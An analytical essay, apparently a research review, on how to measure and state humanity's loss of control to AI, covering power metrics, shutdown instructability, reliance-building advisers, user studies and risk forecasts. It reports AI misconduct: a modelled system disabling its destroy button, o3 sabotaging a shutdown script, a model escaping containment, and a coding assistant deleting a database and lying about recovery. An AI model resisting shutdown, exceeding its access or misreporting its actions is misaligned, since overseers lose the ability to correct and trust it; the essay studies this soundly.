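Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could reach. This is closer to how Chin and colleagues define control, as setting goals and reliably achieving them. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

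I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum is over all the goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

We can apply both measures to the drinks machine, ignoring delay and counting only the four drinks on the buttons as goals:

| What the machine does | Empowerment | Power by goals (ζ = 2) |
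|---|---|---|
| Serves the drink on the button | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Serves juice half the time, whatever the button | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always serves tea | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Has its buttons wired to the wrong drinks | 2 bits | None, because every goal is out of reach |

In the second row, the person has a 50% chance of getting whichever drink they choose, and log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0. With ζ = 2, four unreliable buttons therefore score the same as a machine that only serves tea, though many people would prefer the four buttons. If ζ were only slightly above 1, the score would be close to 1 bit, so the score depends on a judgement about how much reliability matters.

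In the last row, each button still produces its own drink, so empowerment doesn't change. But someone who trusts the labels never gets what they ordered. After a few attempts, they might work out which button gives which drink and recover their power. The metric can account for this because it includes a model of how people behave, but errors in that model will then make the metric wrong too.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use similar miswiring to test a third measure, which they call goal revelation. It is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If a person has two possible goals and reaches the chosen one 90% of the time, with failures that look the same for both, the observer learns 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the outcomes, the person never succeeds, but the observer still learns 0.9 bits because each wrong outcome identifies the goal as well as the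 right one did.

They also propose a calculation that a company could make from records of how people use its product. Let P be the share of sessions in which users achieve the goal they are pursuing, and Q the share in which they would achieve it by chance. Goal revelation must then be at least

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

If users succeed 80% of the time and chance would give 20%, the formula gives 1.2 bits. If their success rate fell to 30%, the result would drop to 0.04 bits, a sign to the company that users' goals had almost stopped affecting outcomes. The formula also gives a positive number when users do worse than chance, so someone has to check that P is greater than Q.

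The company would have to know what each user was trying to do and have a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham's metric has the same requirements, and whoever writes the list has a large influence on the result. A list of drinks, for example, leaves out the goal of getting rid of the machine.

### What a power-maximising AI system might do

Heitzig and Potham intend their metric as an objective for AI systems. Instead of guessing what people want, a system would try to increase their power to get whatever they might want. To combine the power of different people, they use

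P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum is over people and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1. Two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, the combined figure falls to about −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. A dictator's power would therefore do almost nothing to make up for everyone else's lack of it.

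The formula works less well for comparing populations of different sizes. Each additional person adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers P, so a birth would count as a loss of power even if the child grew up to be very powerful. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind when their approach is applied on a very large scale.

They then work out how a system with this objective would behave in simple situations. Some of the results are attractive. The system would not offer people so many options that they started making mistakes, and it would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. If people give or confirm the wrong order 10% of the time and lose 1% of the value for each step of delay, asking once raises the discounted chance that they get what they want from about 89% to 96%. Asking twice would be slightly worse than asking once.

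Other predictions are less welcome. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the system usually leaves the pause button working, unless people depend on the system too much or would press the button too often. But it usually disables the destroy button, even though the possible goals in this model include destroying the system, because its destruction would permanently reduce people's power to achieve everything else it helps them with.

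Heitzig and Potham also suggest, without a formal analysis, that such a system might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate beliefs would make cooperation harder. The system might also gain more power for itself than for people, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it could understand. They say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when doing so increases human power as the metric defines it.

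That defence assumes that the metric is right, which is the point in dispute. If a system that lies to people and cannot be destroyed gets a high score, the score leaves out part of what people want from control. Using such a metric to monitor AI systems would be safer than training them to maximise it. Evidence on how systems trained this way would behave is also limited. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on this approach, reports an experiment in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares, and calls for tests with real people in large environments.

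### Whether people could switch a system off

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control through a single test case, the decision to shut an AI system down. They imagine a chatbot that its developers have trained to keep people talking. The chatbot first influences the conversation, the user decides whether to ask it to stop, and the chatbot then decides whether to comply. It is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

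- **Obedience.** If the user asks it to stop, it stops, along with any other AI systems it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The user asks it to stop whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off if it did. The chatbot must not prevent this by deceiving or threatening them.
- **Caution.** Stopping it would not leave the user below an acceptable level of welfare.

The third condition deals with a system that makes itself indispensable. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system run its records, pharmacy and ventilators, and keeps no alternative. Even if the staff were perfectly vigilant and the system always obeyed, they would never switch it off, because patients would die. Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions will, on average, leave the user at or above the acceptable level.

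Carey and Everitt compare this with "shutdown alignment", which means the system stops whenever the user would be better off if it did, whether or not the user asks. A shutdown-aligned chatbot could manipulate its user and then do the opposite of what they said, provided it had worked out what was good for them. To show what shutdown alignment lacks, Carey and Everitt ask what would happen if the user changed and only wanted to be obeyed. In their example, the user's expected welfare would then be −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot were off.

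A system is called non-obstructive if it still leaves people at least as well off as shutdown would, even after such a change of mind. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the change doesn't make the user less vigilant. This makes precise the difference between a guardian that happens to provide what people want and one they could redirect. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so a system could pass that test by making itself indispensable.

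The definitions are hard to use as measurements. To check for vigilance, we would need to know what is really good for the user, and a developer who knew that could build it into the system and would have much less need for instructions. The conditions also require certainty, so a user who was distracted once would fail the test. Even "stop" can be hard to define, since suddenly switching off a system that runs a power grid could cause a blackout. The definition also doesn't exclude all manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that a system that cured cancer could manipulate people into giving it more computing power and still meet the definition, because they would be better off leaving it on.

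### An adviser whose user stops checking

A user who asks an AI assistant for driving directions may check them at first. After a year of good directions, the user may follow every turn and be unable to find the way alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this process for an AI system that can only give advice.

Let ε be the share of the time that the user does what the system advises. It changes from one round to the next according to

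new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much a message increases the user's reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which does not increase reliance, or a slightly less useful one that does, perhaps because it is flattering. The user rates each message. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser question it less and therefore give it higher ratings. An adviser trained to get high ratings then has a reason to accept a lower rating now in order to build reliance that pays off later.

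In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message costs 0.1 points of approval and raises ε from 0 to 0.01. This adds 0.01 points to every later rating, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If the conversation lasts 15 rounds, a message in the first round has 14 later rounds in which to pay off:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097.

This return is too small to make building reliance worthwhile, so the adviser just answers the question. With 16 rounds, the return is about 0.102, which is enough. If the conversation had no limit and reliance never faded, the adviser would keep building it for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time. The adviser has the same objective in all these cases, so a safety test using only short conversations would miss the problem.

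Oberman measures the user's power by what they could still secure if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. In the example, a user with an ε of 47% can be sure of getting the result they value in only 53% of rounds, even if the adviser is kind and its advice is good. Like the republican idea of freedom, the measure concerns what someone could do to the user.

In the model, checking the system's influence once, before release, does not help, because its influence grows afterwards. A fixed cap on influence would limit how much the user's guarantees could shrink. Regularly erasing the system's memory of the user could remove the incentive to build reliance, if the resets were frequent enough and also returned the user's reliance to its starting level. Neither safeguard would undo harm already done, such as a bad investment made on the adviser's recommendation, and both would make the system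 less useful.

The model is deliberately simple. Its users either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway, while real people also use advice to form their own plans. It leaves out the skills people lose when they stop practicing them, a loss that could reduce their power even if the adviser had no incentive to cause it. Its results apply to one relationship at a time, and Oberman points out that an institution enforcing a limit on AI influence would consist of people who also use AI.

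### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* provides evidence of how people behave with an actual adviser. Its research team, most of whom worked at Anthropic or had ties to groups studying gradual disempowerment, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read and rate the conversations. One Claude model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

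- the user might come to believe something false;
- the user might let the AI system make moral judgements for them;
- the user might let it make personal decisions or write personal messages that didn't reflect their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, but less than 1% of those about software did.

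The team also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by the chatbot and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably underestimates, because people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

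In conversations that carried at least a moderate risk, users often asked directly for verdicts or instructions and seldom objected to the answers. They also rated these conversations more positively than average, which fits Oberman's assumption that people approve of advisers they defer to. Among rated conversations, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But only some users leave ratings, and they may differ from the rest, so neither finding based on ratings necessarily holds for all users.

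The ratings are uncertain. The more capable model came within one level of human raters in over 95% of cases, but that is easy to do on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only in severe cases. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots mislead people more than friends, horoscopes or internet forums do.

The study also defines disempowerment more narrowly than loss of control. The definition covers only whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values. A prisoner could do both and still have almost no control over what happens. Deferring to the chatbot doesn't count as disempowerment on its own, and neither does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars. The study therefore shows that a small share of conversations may weaken people's judgement, but it doesn't measure how much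 influence those people have over anything else.

### Working alone after working with AI

People can take a task back from an AI system only if they are able to do it themselves. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. One group worked through problems with help from GPT-5, which already had the answers and was available in a sidebar. The other group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

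| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first trial is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second trial, they decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in how many problems people skipped was no longer statistically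 significant.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

Part of the effect may come from a lack of practice. One group solved 11 or 12 fraction problems while many people in the other copied answers, so the trials compare using AI with practising. Liu and colleagues also think instant answers make unaided work feel harder. They paid people the same however many problems they solved, and tested them immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so the trials don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or whether years of use would make it larger.

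The trials show that people can do worse alone after a brief period of help, which is a small piece of evidence about their ability to take tasks back. Liu and colleagues describe it as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. But a society can keep control even if many of its members lose skills, provided that enough people retain the important ones. For example, few people can land an aircraft, but passengers don't depend solely on the autopilot as long as their pilots can.

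### How often reviewers overrule AI

When a person has to approve an AI system's decisions, how often they overrule it is, on its own, weak evidence of how much control they have. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases. One reviewer overrules exactly those cases, while another overrules 5% of cases at random and so catches only about one error in 20. Both have the same override rate. A reviewer who never overrules the system may be treating approval as a formality, or may be checking carefully and finding nothing wrong.

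Researchers can learn more by watching how reviewers respond when the researchers know the system is wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct score about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but still gave the correct score less than half the time.

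Reviewers sometimes disregard a system's mistakes. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. They reported that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Staff had other information about each family, which may have helped them notice the errors.

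Overruling a system can also make decisions worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in 2023 that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its bail recommendations. These judges influenced who went to jail, but they did not predict defendants' behaviour more accurately than the algorithm. Some may have had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home. An override rate does not show whether a reviewer made a mistake or was pursuing a different goal.

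All three studies concern systems that produced a score or recommendation for one case at a time. The studies are less informative about people who supervise today's AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result.

### From individuals to humanity

Humanity's control can't be measured by adding up each person's control. Suppose three people choose between two options by majority vote, and each votes at random. If one of them votes for the first option, it wins unless both of the others vote against it, so it has a 75% chance of winning. The capacity of the channel from that person's vote to the result is about 0.19 bits. The three individual capacities add up to about 0.57 bits, but the three votes together determine the result completely, so their combined capacity is 1 bit.

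Adding up individual scores can also give too high a total. Two people who share a room may each be able to set the thermostat to any temperature while the other is out. Each would get a high score, but the room can't be at 18°C and 24°C at the same time.

Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead measure the power of groups directly, by asking which goals their members could reach together. This would suit voters, trade unions and countries. But someone would have to decide which groups to count and what their shared goals are, and predict whether their members would cooperate. For humanity as a whole, people haven't agreed on a list of goals, and nobody has a model that could predict whether people would reach them.

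The studies of AI users are limited in a different way, because they don't cover the institutions through which people influence their shared future. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments and companies will need people's work and taxes less. This could happen even if no chatbot user's judgment or math skills declined. AI assistants might even give people more power over their own affairs, by helping them run a business or challenge a landlord, while their votes and strikes mattered less.

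Conversely, individual scores could fall while society kept the ability to correct its course, if most people became poor at checking AI systems but a few well-staffed public bodies remained good at it. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to observe whether courts, parliaments and regulators can still change what AI systems do against the owners' wishes.

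## How to state loss of control so that it can be checked

Researchers can look for evidence of a loss only after someone has specified what the loss would be. "Humanity could lose control of its future" doesn't do this, since it fits both a machine coup next year and a slow decline of voting over two centuries. A claim that evidence could count against would fill in seven blanks:

*By [when], [who] will have lost [what ability] to [whom or what], compared with [what baseline]. They could recover it [how easily], and the loss would be bad because [why].*

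For example, someone might claim that by 2035 the British government will have lost its present ability to collect taxes without AI, leaving control of tax collection with the company that supplies the system. The claim might add that the government would need several years of hiring and training to recover the ability, and that the loss would be bad because ministers could not refuse the company's terms. Having officials try to collect taxes without AI for a month would test most of this claim. A trial alone could not settle whether the loss would be bad, because that is partly a value judgement.

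### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The table shows the form filled in for this statement, for AI takeover in general and for gradual disempowerment.

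| Blank | AI takeover in general | Christiano's statement | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses? | All humans, including the AI's makers | Presumably the same | Most people, and perhaps everyone |
| What ability? | To correct, stop or replace AI systems | Presumably the same | To influence institutions that need their work, taxes and support |
| To whom or what? | AI systems acting against their makers' intentions | AI systems that have learned to game their training | Companies, states and cultures that run on AI |
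| Compared with what? | Usually the present | Left open | The present, when institutions need people |
| By when? | Often left open | November 2029 | Usually left open |
| How reversible? | Usually permanent | Left open | Harder to reverse each year |
| Why bad? | The AI systems might kill people or waste the future | Left open | Institutions would have less reason to look after people |

An undated prediction of AI takeover can't be proved false, because the takeover could always come later, but some observations would make it less likely. If very capable AI systems repeatedly passed up good opportunities to seize power when they believed nobody was watching, that would be evidence against the claim that such systems tend to seek power. Researchers would first have to show that the systems had not recognised the situation as a test.

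Christiano's statement is better in this respect because it has a deadline, but the word "high" is vague. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the group, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

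The number affects how much three quiet years would prove. Suppose "high" means 30%, a sceptic says 1%, and an onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be the right estimate. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, the onlooker's confidence in the higher estimate should fall from 50% to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99) ≈ 41%.

If "high" means 80%, it should fall to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.99) ≈ 17%. The same uneventful period would therefore be fairly strong evidence against this version of the statement but only weak evidence against the other. Evidence about the mechanism could arrive sooner. If developers found a training method that stopped models from gaming their graders, and it kept working on new tasks and with more capable models, the main reason for the warning would be much weaker.

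The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on the claim that ordinary people have influence because institutions need their work. It would be strong evidence against that claim if AI did most of the paid work in a country and labour's share of income had halved, but voters still replaced governments and passed laws that AI companies opposed. High wages in the early years would be much weaker evidence, since Kulveit and colleagues have a model in which wages rise before they collapse.

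### Garfinkel's three versions

Garfinkel's more precise worries fill in some blanks that the general phrase leaves empty:

| Blank | Little influence | Dissatisfaction | A missed opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses? | Everyone, including the most powerful individuals | Future people | Humanity as a whole |
| What? | Influence over their own lives and surroundings | Satisfaction with their world | The chance to coordinate and choose a future |
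| To whom or what? | Left open | Nobody in particular | Continued competition |
| Compared with what? | Other periods of history | Other periods of history | A future in which humanity took the chance |
| By when? | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| How reversible? | Left open | Left open | Hard to reverse if such chances are rare |
| Why bad? | People could not direct their own lives | Their wishes would go unmet | The people in charge would have chosen something better |

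The first version would be false if a few hundred owners of AI companies kept firm control of their systems, even if everyone else became powerless. The claim of gradual disempowerment could therefore be true of most people even if Garfinkel's first worry turned out to be wrong.

Surveys would be evidence against the second version if they found that people in the countries that relied most on AI were as satisfied as people elsewhere, or as their own parents had been. But researchers would have to rule out that AI systems had persuaded people to be content with less, so they would also want to ask people who had left for places with less AI whether they were glad they had gone.

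The third version is the hardest to check because it compares the actual future with one that never happens. Two outcomes would still be evidence against it. If states used AI to verify treaties and reached lasting agreements, humanity would have taken the opportunity. States might also fail to agree despite excellent verification and friendly relations, which would suggest that there was little opportunity to miss.

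### How wording changes estimates

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It randomly gave them different versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
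| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes one way AI advances could cause the outcome in the first, so its scenario can't be more probable. But its median answer was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference is also smaller than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the means differ by only about three percentage points.

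All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment. Someone who answered 10% might have thought that everyone would die, or that everyone would live comfortably without any say. Answers to the "by when" blank also depended heavily on wording. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, and an even chance that every *occupation* could be fully automated by 2116. The survey was done before AI agents did much useful work, so it is better evidence about the effects of wording than about today's expert opinion.

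The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in 2023, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction or an extreme and extraordinarily long collapse of the world's population or economy, so a rich world in which AI made all the decisions would not have counted.

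The institute then asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The estimates were 40% and 30%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do severe harm and whether that harm would be as bad as extinction, rather than whether AI was dangerous at all. But the second question changed both the time period and the outcomes, so the results don't show which change mattered more.

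The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point, so two people can agree on what to watch for and still disagree almost as much after seeing it.

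One person's estimates can differ just as widely, depending on the outcome. In a 2023 post on his views about "doom", Christiano gave a 22% chance that humans would build AI systems that took over, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that same period. A journalist could have quoted any of these as his estimate of the risk from AI.

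### What 272 experts said about loss of human agency

In a newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which 127 of the experts claimed expertise.

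For each risk in their own fields, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the data, told the experts to use the most severe kind of harm if a risk might cause several.

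Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Only five risks were above 10%, and loss of human agency was not one of them, so its average estimate was between 5% and 10%.

The study put other readings of "loss of control" in separate categories. The experts estimated about a 17% chance that AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones would cause a catastrophe without new precautions, and a 9% chance with them. For AI concentrating power in a few hands, which would include a dictator with obedient AI, the estimates were 18% and 11%. Anyone quoting the study on "loss of control" therefore needs to say which category they mean.

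The category's definition is also broad enough to include people delegating key decisions to AI, which does not by itself mean they lose control. The paper says such delegation could lead to people "feeling disempowered", while the study's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says it could leave them "disempowered". These are different outcomes, because someone can lose all influence without noticing, or feel powerless while still having a vote, a job and the means to change both.

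The experts' comments show that they had different events in mind. One put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with precautions, citing gradual disempowerment and the possible lock-in of values. Another gave a 10% chance of severe harm and wrote about emotional dependence on chatbots, which the expert linked to suicides. A third feared that society would come to rely so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that it could not turn them off. If these answers are averaged, it is unclear what event the result is the probability of.

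The severity scale fits some of these events better than others. Its ten kinds of harm include deaths, damaged infrastructure and violations of privacy, but not losing control of the future. An expert who expected AI to take over all important decisions lawfully, while people grew richer, would have had no obvious place to record that expectation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social change.

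The baseline was unclear too. An expert assessing a different risk, AI that works worse for some groups of people, asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that can make some patients look healthier than they are, so that they miss out on transplants and some would die waiting. But if the alternative is a costly blood test that their insurance won't cover, it is unclear how many of those deaths to blame on the formula. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in income. That would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole had gained.

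The threshold for "catastrophe" also makes the results hard to compare with earlier forecasts. According to Saeri and colleagues, the forecasting tournaments used a stricter definition (800 million deaths in one case) and produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The stricter definition explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Experts who agree to answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

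### One forecaster, four answers

The same forecaster can give very different probabilities for "loss of control" without contradicting themselves. Suppose a forecaster divides the possible futures up to 2040 into five that don't overlap. The numbers are invented.

| What happens by 2040 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. AI systems seize power permanently | 5% |
| B. People hand control to AI, or come to depend on it, and can never take it back | 10% |
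| C. A small group rules everyone else through obedient AI | 12% |
| D. None of these, but some company fails to stop a harmful AI agent for at least a day | 68% |
| E. None of these | 5% |

The forecaster also expects that A, B and C would each include at least one incident of the kind in D. Four journalists now ask for the probability that "we lose control of AI", and each has something different in mind:

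- **Some operator loses control of an AI system for a day.** This happens in A, B, C and D, so the answer is 5 + 10 + 12 + 68 = 95%.
- **Most people lose their influence over the future.** This happens in A, B and C, so the answer is 27%.
- **No human can direct the future any longer.** The rulers in C still can, so only A and B count, and the answer is 15%.
- **AI systems take over against their makers' intentions.** This happens only in A, so the answer is 5%.

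The headlines might range from near certainty to one chance in twenty, though the forecaster's opinion never changed.

Agreement can be just as misleading. A second forecaster might give 15% to A and 0% to B, and so also answer 15% to the third question. But this forecaster would want to spend money on detecting AI systems that seek power, while the first would worry twice as much about dependence as about power-seeking. They would not discover this disagreement by debating whether 15% was the right number.

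### What warning indicators can show

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes to watch for loss of control in the way that intelligence agencies watched for missile launches during the Cold War. Analysts decide beforehand which behaviours would be worrying (indicators), then record documented cases of them (indications). The institute lists seven indicators:

| Indicator | What an AI system does | Which reading it mainly bears on |
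|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues other goals while appearing to cooperate | Takeover |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | Takeover |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control | Takeover and gradual disempowerment |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Resists shutdown, correction or replacement | Takeover |
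| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or help beyond its permissions | Takeover |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | Loss of control of one system |
| Model and behaviour drift | Becomes less reliable or less safe over time | Loss of control of one system, or takeover if it can redesign itself |

The institute distinguishes losing control *of* AI, when a system gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually give up their power. It compares this to the Soviet Union, whose citizens first ceded control to the Communist Party and then found that nobody fully controlled how the system developed. But all seven indicators describe how AI systems behave, so they are much better at detecting a loss of control *of* AI than a gradual loss of control *to* it.

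Even for takeover, an indicator is informative only to the extent that it would be more common if a takeover were coming than if it were not. In 79 of 100 trials in one set of experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that would have shut it down. A system that sought power might do this, but so might one that training had simply pushed to finish its task. The result is good evidence that operators can lose control of a system, but weaker evidence that the system would try to rule anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) mentioned an OpenAI model that had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That happened outside the laboratory, so it is more direct evidence of whether existing safeguards work, but it does not show how a breach would become a permanent loss of human power.

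According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a dangerous process must also have effects in the real world and spread, people must fail to interrupt it, it must grow into a catastrophe for civilisation, and people must then fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The seven indicators mostly concern the start of this sequence. Shutdown drills, tested backups and the time operators take to notice a fault would provide more evidence about the later steps.

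The "capability–control gap" is the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to govern them. Nobody has agreed on a unit for either quantity, which makes the gap hard to graph as a warning sign. The trend can also mislead, because the gap might widen while existing safeguards are still more than adequate, or stay constant at a level that is already unsafe.

The institute combines its indicators into warning levels from 0 to 5. For Level 4, "severe", it lists widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. It needs to be clearer about how many of these conditions must be met. The coding assistant that wiped a company's database also filled it with more than 4,000 fake users and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. The institute finds three indicators in this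 case: deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. There was also concealment and harm, so a quickly contained accident at one company met every condition except widespread incidents. The case falls short of Level 4 if all the conditions are necessary, but if one is enough, the world reached Level 4 some time ago. The institute takes no position on the current level.

Measuring gradual disempowerment would require other indicators, such as how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, or how long a hospital could run with its AI systems switched off. A direct test would be whether regulators can make a large AI company change a profitable product against its wishes. A useful indicator for the concentration of power would be how many people's consent a ruler needs before the army will act.

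### Whether demanding precision favours inaction

Some real dangers are hard to see clearly at first, and a demand for exact claims might give people an excuse to ignore them. Researchers had understood since the 1970s that CFCs could destroy ozone, but in 1985 British scientists reported a loss over Antarctica far larger than models had predicted. Someone who had insisted on a correct forecast of where and how fast ozone would be lost before acting would have waited too long. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly warns that "unknown unknowns" dominate the risk from AI, and that future systems could escape control in ways nobody has foreseen.

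A claim can be precise without being certain or complete. In June 1981, American health officials reported that five young men in Los Angeles had a rare form of pneumonia. In September 1982, still not knowing the cause, the officials published a definition of what they now called AIDS, based on unusual diseases in people with no known reason for weak immunity. The definition was imperfect, and they revised it several times, but it let doctors in different cities count the same thing. The pattern of cases suggested that the disease spread through blood and sex. In March 1983, before scientists had established that a virus was the cause, officials advised people at high risk not to donate blood.

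The seven blanks can work the same way. Someone can write "between 2030 and 2060" or "unknown" in a blank and revise it later. Leaving a blank open is a problem only when people argue as if they had filled it in. Not knowing the date is a reason to look for earlier signs, and not knowing how reversible the loss is is a reason to test whether people can still do without the system.

How precise an estimate has to be depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a shutdown drill costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. It is worth paying for if the chance of that loss is above

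10 million / 100 billion = 0.01%.

A shutdown drill is justified whether the risk is 1% or 20%. A worldwide halt to AI development needs a stronger case, because it would be far more expensive and would delay medical treatments, but it does not need proof, which might arrive only after the point of no return. The institute argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That is reasonable, but governments would still have to know which worst case to prepare for, because shutdown drills would do little to preserve workers' political influence, and a tax on AI profits would not stop a system that had copied itself to another company's servers.

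The objection is weaker because sceptics have to be precise too. "Humans will stay in control" leaves the same details unspecified, and it can seem impossible to refute because almost any future leaves some human in charge of something. A sceptic could instead predict that in 2035, voters in most democracies will still be able to make AI companies change their products against the owners' wishes, and that essential services will be able to run for a month without AI. The sceptic would be wrong if legislators passed laws requiring such changes and companies ignored them without penalty, or if a hospital had to close when its AI supplier failed.
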